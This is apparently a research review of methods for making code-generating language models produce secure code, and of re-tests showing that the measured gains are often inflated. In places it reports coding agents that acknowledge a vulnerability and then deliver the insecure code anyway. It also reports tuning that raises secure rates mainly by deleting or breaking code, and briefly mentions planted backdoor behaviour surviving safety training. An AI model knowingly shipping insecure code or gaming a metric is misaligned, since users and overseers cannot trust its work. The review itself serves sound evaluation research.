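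SecPI trains models to think about likely weaknesses without being reminded. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of a large public set of Python problems and had GPT-4o mini select those where a solution could contain a weakness. This left 1,327 problems involving 78 CWE entries, including some in cryptography. They then gave DeepSeek R1 detailed instructions to solve each problem by listing the weaknesses that might apply, drafting the code, checking the draft against the list and revising it.

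The security instructions were then removed, and the target model was trained on the plain problem followed by DeepSeek's reasoning and code. The model learned to go through the list whenever it received a programming task. Preparing the data and training a 32-billion-parameter model cost less than $100.

On CWEval, QwQ's functional-and-secure rate rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. On BaxBench, where models write complete server applications and the benchmark runs working exploits against them, the rate rose from about 18% to 22.0%. The models at first produced too few working BaxBench applications for a useful comparison, so Wang and colleagues taught them the benchmark's format before measuring their baseline. Across four models of 14 to 70 billion parameters (QwQ and three distilled from DeepSeek R1), the average gains were 9.3 percentage points on CWEval and 2.3 on BaxBench.

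Among programs that worked, the share that were also secure rose much more, by an average of 23 points on both benchmarks. If the models had produced as many working applications on BaxBench as before, and all had improved about equally, average rises of 23 and 2.3 points would be consistent only if about one application in ten worked. QwQ alone had a higher rate than that, so some of the models may have produced fewer working applications after training.

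On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems unrelated to security, scores changed by anywhere from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 2. General coding ability did not improve much, so it can't explain the better security results. Simply asking OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 for secure code also lowered their scores on these problems, by 4.1 and 6.2 points respectively.

### Weaknesses and languages missing from the training data

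SafeCoder changes the probability of particular tokens in particular settings, such as 2048 in a call that generates an RSA key, so there is no strong reason to expect it to affect unrelated weaknesses. In He and colleagues' tests, it mostly did not. They tested four of the models on 15 tasks involving weaknesses absent from the training pairs, including three on hardcoded credentials. Compared with ordinary tuning, SafeCoder lowered StarCoder 1B's secure rate from 61.4% to 57.4% and changed Code Llama's and Phi-2's by no more than about a point. Only Mistral improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%.

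SecPI trains models in a procedure they can apply to any weakness they have already learned about. Its training problems were all in Python, yet the functional-and-secure rate on CWEval's tasks in other languages rose by 14.0 points for QwQ and by 4.5 to 6.1 points for the other three models. This transfer is much better than StarCoder's with RSA keys in Go and Java, but the methods can't be compared fairly because the SecPI models are at least 14 times larger than StarCoder 1B and reason before they answer.

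Wang and colleagues also trained QwQ only on injection weaknesses, in which a program treats an attacker's input as a command, and tested it on memory-handling errors. They report that the share of its programs that both worked and were secure rose by 9.9 points, but their detailed results give 8.9. In those results, this share is also higher than the share of working programs that were secure, which is impossible, so the two rows may have swapped labels. Both rows show an improvement, as do the results for training on memory errors and testing on injection, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

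Secure-Instruct offers weaker evidence on the same point. Its 856 training pairs covered 25 weaknesses, while its tests covered 44. Training on the pairs still worked about as well as training on the small set of secure programs that covered all 44. Either the training carried over to weaknesses the pairs did not cover, or the insecure examples in the pairs made up for the narrower coverage.

For cryptographic defaults, whether training carries over to related choices matters as much as whether it carries over to other languages. SecPI's reasoning step could in principle help a model that overuses SHA-256 to treat passwords differently from certificates, because the model can consider what the hash is for before choosing one. Testing this would require giving the model both password and certificate tasks, in languages inside and outside the training data, and running unit tests as well as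 a security check on its code.

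## Re-testing models trained to write secure code

SafeCoder's good results came from separate tests of security and coding ability. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked each program for both security and correctness in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, later retitled *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. By that measure, many attempts to make a model more secure left it worse than the original.

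### Four techniques and seven models

Of the four techniques in the study, SVEN and SafeCoder involve training, while CodeGuard+ and PromSec leave the model's parameters unchanged. CodeGuard+ adds security hints to the prompt and steers the choice of tokens as the model writes. PromSec runs a scanner on the model's code, uses a separate neural network to repair any flaws the scanner finds, and has the model turn the repaired code into a new prompt. It repeats this until the scanner finds nothing.

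Dai and colleagues applied these techniques to Code Llama 7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Mistral 7B and StarCoder 1B, except that PromSec doesn't work with StarCoder. They ran only PromSec on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, because the other techniques need access that OpenAI doesn't give. They tested the models on 1,140 ordinary Python tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,201 security-related ones from SecCodePLT. The SecCodePLT tasks didn't have adequate unit tests, so they used a language model to write them.

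A program counted as secure if none of three analysers (CodeQL, Bandit and Bearer) reported a weakness. The main measure was the functional-and-secure rate. A second measure, SAFE, gives partial credit:

score = secure · (eᵖ − 1)/(e − 1)

Here secure is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if it isn't, and p is the share of unit tests the program passes. A secure program that passes half its tests scores about 0.38, and an insecure one scores 0.

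On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec lowered both measures. CodeGuard+ improved Code Llama and Mistral but made DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder worse. It also had an unfair advantage, because Dai and colleagues chose its hints after scanning the unmodified model's answers for weaknesses. Almost nothing improved on SecCodePLT, but its tasks were so hard that GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.7% of them, which left little room for any technique to show a benefit.

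The results for PromSec with the two OpenAI models on BigCodeBench show how the measures can diverge.

| Measure | GPT-3.5, before → after | GPT-4o, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 99.0% → 99.1% | 99.0% → 99.0% |
| Secure according to Bearer | 64.5% → 73.3% | 64.0% → 68.6% |
| Secure according to Bandit | 75.4% → 84.7% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Passes all unit tests | 50.8% → 31.7% | 60.4% → 46.2% |
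| Functional and secure | 32.2% → 24.5% | 37.7% → 35.6% |
| SAFE score | 44.5 → 38.1 | 47.9 → 47.7 |

The share of working programs that were secure (the functional-and-secure rate divided by the pass rate) rose from about 63% to 77% for both models, but far fewer programs still worked. Some of that rise may be due to PromSec breaking the code for riskier tasks and leaving the code for easier ones intact.

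### How worse code can look more secure

Suppose that a model writes 100 password functions before security tuning and 100 after it. These numbers are invented.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works and uses bcrypt | 40 | 30 |
| Works and uses MD5 | 40 | 20 |
| Doesn't work, no weakness found | 10 | 45 |
| Doesn't work and uses MD5 | 10 | 5 |

The secure rate rises from 50% to 75%, because a function without a hash can't contain a weak hash. The functional-and-secure rate falls from 40% to 30%. Among the working programs, the share that use bcrypt rises from 50% to 60%. The model has therefore improved a little, but much less than the secure rate suggests.

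Dai and colleagues read 183 cases in which a technique had turned one of DeepSeek-Coder's insecure but working programs into a broken one with no detected weakness. In 143 of them (78%), the technique had simply removed the code that contained the weakness. The share was lowest for SafeCoder, at 12 of 20, and highest for PromSec, at 58 of 63. A few of the other programs were junk, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. In one CodeGuard+ example, a function that should have created a list of files consisted only of its imports and its first line.

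Deletion can't explain all the damage, because the techniques also broke programs that had nothing to fix. On BigCodeBench, SafeCoder broke between 21% (Qwen2.5-Coder) and 84% (Mistral) of the programs that had previously worked and passed all three analysers.

### Two more tests of SafeCoder

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) used their *CWEval* benchmark to test the SafeCoder version of Code Llama 7B that He and colleagues had released. It wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks. The share that worked fell from 30.8% for the base model to 15.4% with SafeCoder, and the share that was both functional and secure fell from 13.8% to 7.4%. With 50 attempts per task, the chance that at least one program was both fell from 58.4% to 24.2%.

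The share of programs that worked but were insecure also fell, from 17.0% to 8.0%, mostly because fewer programs worked. Among the working programs, 55% were insecure before and 52% after, so someone who throws away broken code and tries again would end up with an insecure program about as often as before.

Peng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. A benchmark like HumanEval would not detect this, because its problems rarely involve files, passwords or system commands.

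Wu and colleagues compared their method, SecCoderX, with SafeCoder and with ProSec, which uses preference training on insecure and repaired programs. These are their CyberSecEval results for SafeCoder and ProSec. The combined score again counts the part of the task a program performs, but only if the program is secure.

| Starting model | Secure rate: before, SafeCoder, ProSec | Combined score: before, SafeCoder, ProSec |
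|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B Instruct | 64.5%, 79.1%, 77.0% | 21.0%, 18.7%, 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B Instruct | 62.4%, 70.2%, 71.7% | 26.5%, 22.5%, 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct | 61.5%, 67.9%, 69.3% | 32.0%, 24.3%, 16.1% |

The secure rate rose and the combined score fell in all six comparisons. Wu and colleagues had a competing method, so they stood to gain if the older methods did badly, but their results agree with those of Peng and of Dai, who had no such method.

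The causes seem to differ between models. SafeCoder raised Code Llama's score on an extended HumanEval from 26.0% to 34.9%, so its general coding ability had not declined. Its losses on security tasks are consistent with the suspicion that it avoids risky operations. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, however, fell from 79.9% to 62.1% on the same general test. SafeCoder's ordinary training examples come from an older public dataset, which may have overwritten better tuning that Qwen already had. Training Qwen on those ordinary examples alone would show how much of the loss comes from the security pairs.

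### Static analysers as graders

In Dai and colleagues' study, CodeQL rated nearly 100% of programs secure for every model, including the unmodified ones, which left little room to detect an improvement. Bearer and Bandit gave most models scores about 25 points lower on BigCodeBench. For Qwen2.5-Coder with SafeCoder, the secure rate was 98.8% with CodeQL, 74.8% with Bandit and 65.4% with Bearer. Bearer most often flagged broken or risky cryptography (CWE-327), which it reported 200 times. Some of these reports may concern harmless uses, since BigCodeBench is a general programming benchmark.

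Dai and colleagues also checked a sample of SVEN's programs by hand. Their published counts cover 42 programs, of which 21 were vulnerable. CodeQL detected two of the vulnerable programs, Bandit three and Bearer nine. Language models did no better as judges, since Qwen2.5 72B detected 20 but also flagged 18 of the 21 secure programs, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged all 42.

Their definition of a vulnerability is sometimes strict. In one program that they say CodeQL wrongly passed, the fault is running a user's shell script without checking it for malicious commands, but the task was to run that script. Other misses are harder to dispute. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a paper for an AAAI symposium, includes a SVEN program that decodes a login token with Python's `pickle` format, which lets an attacker run any code. Bandit and GPT-4o flagged the program but CodeQL did not, apparently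 because it lost track of the attacker's data inside an error-handling block.

Peng and colleagues give a similar example, a program that checks whether a web address belongs to a trusted site. CodeQL's rule looks for a few known faulty ways of doing this. It missed two slightly different faulty versions and flagged a correct one. Peng and colleagues also report that when they re-ran CyberSecEval's own analyser on the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples, it flagged only 562, partly because the samples were incomplete.

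Comparing methods by their published scores is even less reliable. According to *Position*, the SVEN and SafeCoder papers used CodeQL on small sets of unfinished programs, the PromSec paper used Bandit for Python and another analyser for Java on its own data, and the CodeGuard+ paper used two analysers on 91 modified prompts. A score of 80% on one of these tests therefore doesn't mean the same as 80% on another. When the CodeGuard+ paper required SVEN's programs to be both secure and functional, SVEN's score dropped from 71.9% to 29.1%. Tessa and colleagues call 29.1% an upper bound, since more scanners would find more weaknesses. But more scanners also raise more false alarms, so the true rate could be higher.

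*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, ran three of the methods through the same test. Each method made ten attempts at 67 Python tasks, and missing answers counted as failures. CodeQL found no weakness in 64.8% of the programs expected from SafeCoder, but only 3.0% passed unit tests for both function and security. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 10.2% passed the unit tests and satisfied every analyser. A stricter rule can't produce a higher rate, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The results show that CodeQL's check is far too lenient, but they can't show whether the training helped, because the test left out the untouched base models.

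### How developers have responded

Some developers now use the functional-and-secure rate, or something close to it, as their main measure. Wu and colleagues call the problem a "functionality–security paradox" and designed SecCoderX's reward to avoid it. Unlike the two older methods, SecCoderX slightly raised Wu and colleagues' combined score.

Wang and colleagues also scored functionality and security together when they compared SecPI with PurpCode, another model trained for security. PurpCode produced code that was both functional and secure less often than SecPI versions of models from the same family.

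*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) takes the same approach to methods that act while the model is writing. An earlier method, CodeGuarder, reduced the share of working programs by 17.6% on average compared with a plain request. Its security gains only offset this loss, so the functional-and-secure rate barely changed. The paper's own method, SecGent, beat the best existing alternative on that rate by an average of 15.5% in relative terms.

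Under joint scoring, a model no longer benefits from deleting code, but the tests still aren't independent because the developers choose the tasks and the detectors.

### Three explanations for a fragile gain

A security gain can disappear in a later test because the original detector passed insecure code, or because the new test includes weaknesses the training didn't cover. The model may also have kept its old habit, which returns when conditions change. This report calls only this last case masking. If a model never learned to avoid short keys, its rate of short keys never fell, so there was nothing to mask. *Position* instead uses "masking" for code that avoids an analyser's patterns while staying vulnerable.

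The re-tests give plenty of evidence that counting code as secure because it passed a detector inflated the results. Another case comes from model editing, which changes a small part of a model's parameters directly instead of retraining it. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one editing method raised CodeGen 6B's secure rate on weaknesses outside the editing data from 54.9% to 78.9% at a temperature of 0.8. The model's HumanEval score at that temperature fell from 14.0% to 2.5%, leaving it barely able to write working code.

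Their study also tests whether editing a model against some weaknesses reduces others. The editing data covered nine kinds of weakness, and CodeQL checked programs for those nine and for 17 others, including weak cryptography and hardcoded credentials. The table shows secure rates for DINM, the method with the largest gains on the nine.

| Model | Weaknesses in the editing data | Other weaknesses |
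|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.7% → 79.2% | 53.6% → 60.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.8% → 74.7% | 49.3% → 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 73.2% → 80.2% | 57.4% → 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 78.8% → 82.5% | 58.6% → 59.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 66.8% → 80.4% | 49.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 74.1% → 71.4% | 61.2% → 65.7% |

The average gain was about 7.5 points on the nine and 3.5 on the others. For three of the models, almost none of the gain on the nine extended to the others. DINM also made the models somewhat worse at coding, so part of these gains may come from code that doesn't work.

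The benefits of fine-tuning may be even narrower and apply only to the programs used in training. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* tests this with three new unfinished programs involving the same kinds of weakness. The benefits carried over, but unevenly, and three programs are too few to show how reliably they do so.

### Does the old habit return?

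Rewording a request is one way to look for masking. *Position* describes a test in which GPT-4o rewrote an instruction in the prompt as a student's question. The secure rate of Code Llama with SafeCoder, as measured by CodeQL, fell from 89.0% to 86.3%. The original Code Llama had scored 57.0% in He and colleagues' tests, so most of the measured gain remained after the rewording.

Sun and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, because they also gave the reworded prompts to the untouched models. They changed the comments, imports and surrounding code of one database task without changing what the program should do. Averaged over three temperatures, the models edited with DINM had higher secure rates than the untouched ones in all six cases. The largest difference was for CodeGen, whose secure rate was 94.9% with DINM and 78.3% without it. This is evidence against masking, at least for one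 well-known weakness and mild changes to the prompt.

Security training may transfer less easily to another programming language. In StarCoder 1B, the effect of SafeCoder's training on RSA keys didn't carry over from Python to Go. This isn't clear evidence of masking, because the model already generated Python code with secure keys most of the time before SafeCoder training.

For commercial products, the most important change of conditions is further training, since a company may train a model to write secure code and then tune it for something else. No public experiment seems to have taken a model trained to avoid ordinary insecure defaults, trained it further on harmless data without trying to preserve the secure habits, and measured whether it returned to its original rate of insecure code.

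The nearest work is again by Sun and colleagues, who warn that ordinary tuning for working code can overwrite a security edit. Their method, SafeEdit, adds a penalty that protects the edit during tuning. Across eight models, it raised first-attempt HumanEval scores by 12 to 16 points over the edited versions and largely preserved their security. The penalty apparently prevents most of the loss, but this result doesn't show how much security a model would lose without it.

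In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested harmless fine-tuning on models that had been through normal post-training but no security tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B Instruct on online comments that contained no code. Polite comments raised the number of detected weaknesses by 16% in relative terms, and hostile comments raised it by 34%, while the code worked at least as well as before. The increase averaged 27% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen, and it grew with longer training.

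The result suggests that a model's code can get worse without training on any insecure code. But the tasks came from HumanEval, which offers few chances to write a serious vulnerability, and one of the two detectors was Pylint, which mainly checks code quality. Wu, Li and colleagues also didn't test the original base models, so the extra weaknesses could be new rather than a return of those models' insecure defaults.

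Safety training for chat models is a closer parallel in procedure. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and did more damage when it came after the safety training than before it. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which later training easily changes. A model usually chooses a password hash well into a program, so its security tuning might be more durable, or might fail for different reasons. Researchers have also found that behaviour deliberately planted in a model can survive safety training. However, that behaviour often depends on a trigger absent from the safety training, whereas a habit of using MD5 appears in the ordinary requests that security tuning covers.

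Even a direct test could mislead if the later training data contained insecure code. A model that went back to hashing passwords with MD5 after training on hundreds of new MD5 examples might have relearned the behaviour from them. If the later data contained no password functions, it would be much more likely that the old behaviour had survived the secure-code training.

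## Whether models know the secure choice they fail to make

A model that hashes passwords with MD5 may never have learned that bcrypt is better, or it may have learned this and still use MD5. In the first case, training has to teach the model something new, but in the second, a reward for secure code could be enough to change its default.

Public code contains a lot of MD5, and public discussion of code contains a lot of warnings about it, so a fine-tuned model could inherit from its base model both the habit of using MD5 and the knowledge that it is insecure. It could also inherit only the habit. Post-training on examples of security advice might then add the knowledge without changing the code the model writes by default.

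### Reviewing their own code

For *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 programming tasks each. They checked the 250 programs with an analyser from their own company, Cobalt AI. For 90 of the programs, the analyser used a solver to find an input that would trigger a fault. For example, a C program might reserve memory for n four-byte numbers. If n is 2³⁰ + 1, the size in bytes no longer fits in 32 bits and wraps around to 4, so the program writes far past the end of the memory it reserved.

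Blain and Noiseux then returned 89 of these programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. The rate ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large.

Asking for secure code from the start helped much less, lowering the number of vulnerable programs only from 162 to 152, or four percentage points. Treating the programs as independent gives an interval from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of 4.5, so the instruction may have had no effect. Cryptography and password tasks improved modestly, while memory allocation hardly changed.

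Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't apply it when they write code. The review test is weak support for this because it included no secure programs. A model that labels everything vulnerable would score 100%, and Llama 3.3 70B did label everything vulnerable in Dai and colleagues' test. Of the 90 programs in the review test, 68 were in C, so the result is little evidence about hashes and keys in languages like Python.

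Models are also better at spotting flaws than at fixing them. When Rashidi gave models insecure programs to repair, the models fixed most of the programs, but in 16% of repairs they removed the insecure pattern without adding the secure one. Larger models did better. Such a repair might delete the call to MD5 and then store the password as plain text. A model that does this has associated MD5 with insecurity but hasn't supplied a secure replacement.

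### Knowing the rules

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: AI Secure Code Generation*, tested what models know about secure coding separately from the code they write. They turned 456 published secure-coding rules from three collections into 6,382 questions with fixed answers. The questions covered what a rule requires, why breaking it is dangerous, how to follow it and when it applies. They tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct and two versions of that Qwen model with added security training. Average scores on the three collections ranged from 86.2% to 96.5%.

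The same models did much worse when they had to write programs for CWEval.

| Model and set-up | Programs that work | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 68.9% | 41.2% |
| The same, with a security reminder | 68.1% | 42.9% |
| The same, after SafeCoder training | 65.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9% | 60.5% |
| The same, with a security reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% |
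| The same, with files, a shell and development tools | 96.6% | 91.6% |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini improved by almost 12 points with a reminder and by 31 with tools, although its parameters stayed the same. A reminder gives a model little information about how to write a particular defence, so most of the gain from the reminder probably came from knowledge the model already had. The gain with tools is harder to interpret, since a model that can run its code can also discover mistakes it did not foresee.

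Qwen gained less than two points from the reminder, despite its high scores on the questions. Answering a question about a rule correctly may be much easier than recalling the rule while writing a program. Across ten models, those that scored higher on the questions also wrote more programs that were both secure and working on CWEval (a rank correlation of 0.71), but a more capable model would probably do better at both anyway.

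SafeCoder's training changed Qwen's knowledge scores by at most one point, but it raised the share of BaxBench server applications that both worked and were secure from 3.8% to 8.4%. This is consistent with the training changing how Qwen writes code rather than what it knows. However, the knowledge scores were already so high that the test could hardly have detected new knowledge, and the training didn't improve the code at all on CWEval.

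Models also apply secure practices where they don't fit. In one CWEval task, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini criticised and revised its own program, switching AES from CBC mode to GCM. GCM is usually the better choice, but the task required CBC and the new program failed its tests.

### Naming the defence and leaving it out

More direct evidence comes from models that write down the right defence but don't implement it. Lagonsin's *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, a July 2026 article on the trade site SecurityBrief, describes several such cases from a study by Ilya Kabanov. Kabanov is a former Google manager who founded the research lab The Weather Report (IT Ops Query, *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps*, podcast episode, 2026). The security company Checkmarx paid for the study and says on the report's web page, *Capability Without Security* (2026), that the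 lab kept full control of the tests and conclusions.

Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 200 tasks from two benchmarks, CyberSecEval and SusVibes. SusVibes tasks are set in open-source projects and based on vulnerabilities those projects once had. The models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% was also free of the weakness in question. Lagonsin gives this second range as a share of all answers, while Checkmarx gives it as a share of working answers. The two readings are fairly close because most answers worked.

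In several cases, a model named the exact defence in its planning notes and then wrote the vulnerable version. Those cases don't show how often this happens, but *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) gives a rate for coding agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps. It examines the records of 434 runs that had produced a vulnerability. In 90 of them (20.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. In the other runs, the agent may have missed the risk or noticed it without mentioning it.

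Kabanov also tested whether planning helps. A general instruction to follow good security practice improved results by 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. When the models first had to write a threat model (a list of ways an attacker could misuse the program), the share of answers that worked and were secure rose to 43–49%. A security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%.

The models wrote those threat models themselves, so the improvement suggests that they had useful knowledge they weren't applying. Extra computation is a less likely explanation. The added steps cost four to five times as much as writing the code alone, but telling the models to reason harder halved the number of working solutions without improving security.

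Naming the weakness for the model helps little, at least in large projects. In the SusVibes paper, Songwen Zhao (2025) reports that hints naming the relevant CWE entry raised the share of secure solutions by only about three percentage points and lowered the share of working solutions by up to seven. In a large project, a model has to know the right defence and also find where to put it. Choosing a password hash usually involves only a line or two of code, so a hint may work better there than these results suggest.

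A broad request for quality can also bring out security knowledge. In the same study of coding agents, some tasks depended on a security rule that the request didn't mention. Asking for production-ready code cut failures on these tasks from 16 of 66 runs to 4. But when the request itself contained an insecure instruction, asking for production-ready code raised failures from 8.3% to 25.0%.

### A shared direction for secure cryptography

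Questions and planning notes show only what a model writes. Researchers can also study the numbers it computes internally. For every token, each layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in space and the difference between two lists as an arrow between the two points.

Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues used this idea in a method called CrypSteer. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in Java, TypeScript, C# and Python, covering ten kinds of cryptographic error. The programs in each pair do the same job but differ in one decision, such as whether an RSA key has 2048 or 1024 bits, whether a salt is random or constant, or whether the hash function is SHA-256 or SHA-1.

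The researchers ran a model on an insecure program and its secure version, and averaged the model's activations over each program at a chosen middle layer. They then subtracted the insecure program's average from the secure program's to get a vector for that repair. Vectors for the same error pointed in similar directions across languages, with an average cosine similarity between 0.61 and 0.69, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For different errors in the same language, the average was only 0.10 to 0.13.

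Although small, that second figure is above zero, so the ten repairs have something in common. To isolate it, the researchers averaged the arrows for the four layouts of each program, leaving 12,000, and scaled them all to the same length. Otherwise some errors would have dominated, since their arrows were up to 22 times as long as others. They then looked for the line that lies closest to all the arrows, which means finding the direction v of length 1 that maximises

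(1/N) · Σ (uᵢ · v)²

where uᵢ is one of the N scaled arrows. Because squaring hides which way an arrow points, they also checked which end of the line was the secure one. The calculation produces several candidate lines, and they kept the one on which the most kinds of repair pointed the same way.

When they repeated this with 70% of the programs, between 89% and 98% of the repairs in the remaining programs also pointed in the secure direction.

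Finally, they added the shared direction to each model's activations at every step as it wrote new programs, without changing the parameters or prompts. Each model wrote 6,000 programs under each condition.

| Model | Secure, unchanged | Secure, direction added | Secure, direction reversed | Secure and valid, unchanged → added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 77.1% | 33.2% | 47.5% → 57.2% |
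| CodeGemma 7B | 46.3% | 56.7% | 28.6% | 21.3% → 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.2% | 67.0% | 36.2% | 44.8% → 50.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 64.2% | 69.5% | 50.4% | 50.6% → 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 61.9% | 68.7% | 50.8% | 55.8% → 60.9% |

Secure choices rose by 5.28 to 15.00 percentage points. The gains shrank to 2.32 to 9.67 points when a program also had to be valid to count, meaning it parses or compiles and contains the required operations. This check doesn't run the program, so some valid programs may still not work.

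One direction can't contain the code for making a random salt in four languages, so the models must already have been able to write these secure versions. Adding the direction made them do so more often. Even when the researchers left out one kind of error and computed the direction from the other nine, secure choices for the omitted kind rose by 3.9 to 13.2 points on average.

It is less clear that the direction represents security. The secure programs in the pairs tend to use newer algorithms, larger numbers and random values, so the direction might instead represent code that looks modern or professional. The pairs also treat SHA-256 as the secure alternative to SHA-1, so pushing a password program in this direction could leave it with a hash that is still too fast.

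Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) had earlier found a security direction using a different method in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*. They showed a model a secure and an insecure version of some code as options A and B, and compared its activations when the answer was the secure option with those when it was the insecure one. In one example, they then compared the activations with this direction across two password functions. The activations aligned with it most strongly in the secure function and pointed the opposite way in the one using MD5.

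Wendlinger and colleagues conclude that models are "often aware" of a flaw while writing it, which is more than the example shows. Activations have to differ between MD5 and a better hash for the model to write different code after each, so a difference alone doesn't show that the model represents MD5 as a mistake. The steering results are stronger evidence, because changing the activations changed the code.

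Steering a model towards insecure choices was easier than steering it towards secure ones in their tests. Lu and colleagues' figures show the same imbalance in all five models. For Llama, some of the drop in secure choices may come from damage to the code, since the share of valid programs also fell from 73% to 54%. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of valid programs did not fall, yet secure choices still dropped by almost 14 points.

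*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) narrows down where such a distinction arises by switching off individual attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, and checking which ones affect security. It then steers the model at those heads, adding a separate direction for correctness so that the safer code still works.

### Ranking two programs and judging one

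Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) show in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* that telling from a model's activations whether any given program is secure is much harder than finding a shared direction. They gave eight models C programs from before and after security fixes, and computed an average direction from fixed code to vulnerable code. In 87% to 88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along that direction than its repaired version.

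They then trained a simple classifier to label programs one at a time. Its best AUROC was about 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable program scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing gives 0.5. A small neural network did no better. The same kind of classifier distinguished types of weakness well, with a median AUROC of 0.88.

The ranking can be good even when the labels are poor. Suppose one program scores 10 before its fix and 9 after it, and another scores 40 before and 39 after. The vulnerable version scores higher each time, but no cut-off separates the vulnerable programs from the secure ones, because scores differ far more between programs than between the two versions of one program.

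This is compatible with both steering studies, because both methods started from comparisons. CrypSteer subtracts one version of a program from another, and Wendlinger and colleagues showed the model both versions at once. Writing code also involves comparison, since a model about to name a hash function assigns probabilities to MD5 and its alternatives after the same preceding text. A model could therefore have the information it needs to choose a hash even if its activations don't label finished programs well.

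Melo and colleagues also note that their pairs always compare code before and after an edit, so the direction may partly reflect what edited code looks like in general. They ruled out program length as the explanation, but didn't have enough C programs with harmless edits to test for this effect. CrypSteer's pairs avoid much of the problem because a language model wrote both versions and changed only the cryptographic decision.

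### Tracing the knowledge to the base model

All five CrypSteer models were already instruction-tuned. The results show that they distinguish secure from insecure choices, but they could have learned this in pretraining, instruction tuning or both.

Of the eight models that Melo and colleagues tested, six were instruction-tuned and the two StarCoder2 models appear to be base versions. The StarCoder2 models' best AUROCs, corrected for program length, were 0.644 and 0.641, compared with 0.643 to 0.657 for the tuned models. Pretraining alone therefore seems able to produce a signal of about this strength. This is only a hint, because the models come from different families and the programs were C code with few cryptographic decisions.

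The CrypSteer experiment still needs to be run on a base model and its tuned version. Researchers would give both versions the same program pairs as plain text, because a base model may fail a quiz or a review simply from not having learned to answer questions. They would compute a direction for each version and test how well it ranked new pairs. They would then have both versions complete the same unfinished programs, with and without the direction added.

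If the base model ranked the pairs as well as its fine-tuned version and responded as strongly to steering, the knowledge would have come from pretraining. If both models also wrote insecure code at about the same rate, post-training would have preserved both the knowledge and the insecure default. If the base model ranked the pairs poorly, that would suggest that tuning had added the distinction between secure and insecure code, or had at least made it much easier to detect.

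Token probabilities would give a simpler check on the habit itself. One can stop a program just before the model chooses an RSA key length and compute

log(P(2048) / P(1024))

in both versions. This would reveal a shift even if the most likely token stayed the same, which the comparison by Munir and colleagues couldn't do.

To show that security tuning masks an insecure default, researchers would have to compare a model before and after that tuning. Finding that the tuned model still represents the insecure option wouldn't be enough, because even a model that reliably avoids writing MD5 has to represent it in some way to recognise it in someone else's code. Bringing the insecure code back by reversing a direction wouldn't be enough either, since reversal made all five CrypSteer models less secure even though none had been security-tuned.

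The better test of whether security tuning removed an insecure default is to repeat the probability measurement in ordinary conditions that the tuning didn't cover. As an invented example, suppose that tuning on Python examples lowered the probability of a 1024-bit key from 30% to 1% in Python but left it at 30% in Go. The tuning would then have masked the insecure default, even if the model could explain for either language why 1024 bits is too short.

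## Coding products built on another developer's model

Measuring token probabilities before and after tuning requires access to both models, which outsiders seldom have when the tuned model is a commercial product. Composer 2, the coding model Anysphere offers in its editor Cursor, is a partial exception. Anysphere built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Cursor's researchers have described the training in some detail. Composer 2's weights are private, so outsiders have to judge it by the code it writes.

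### How Kimi K2.5 became Composer 2

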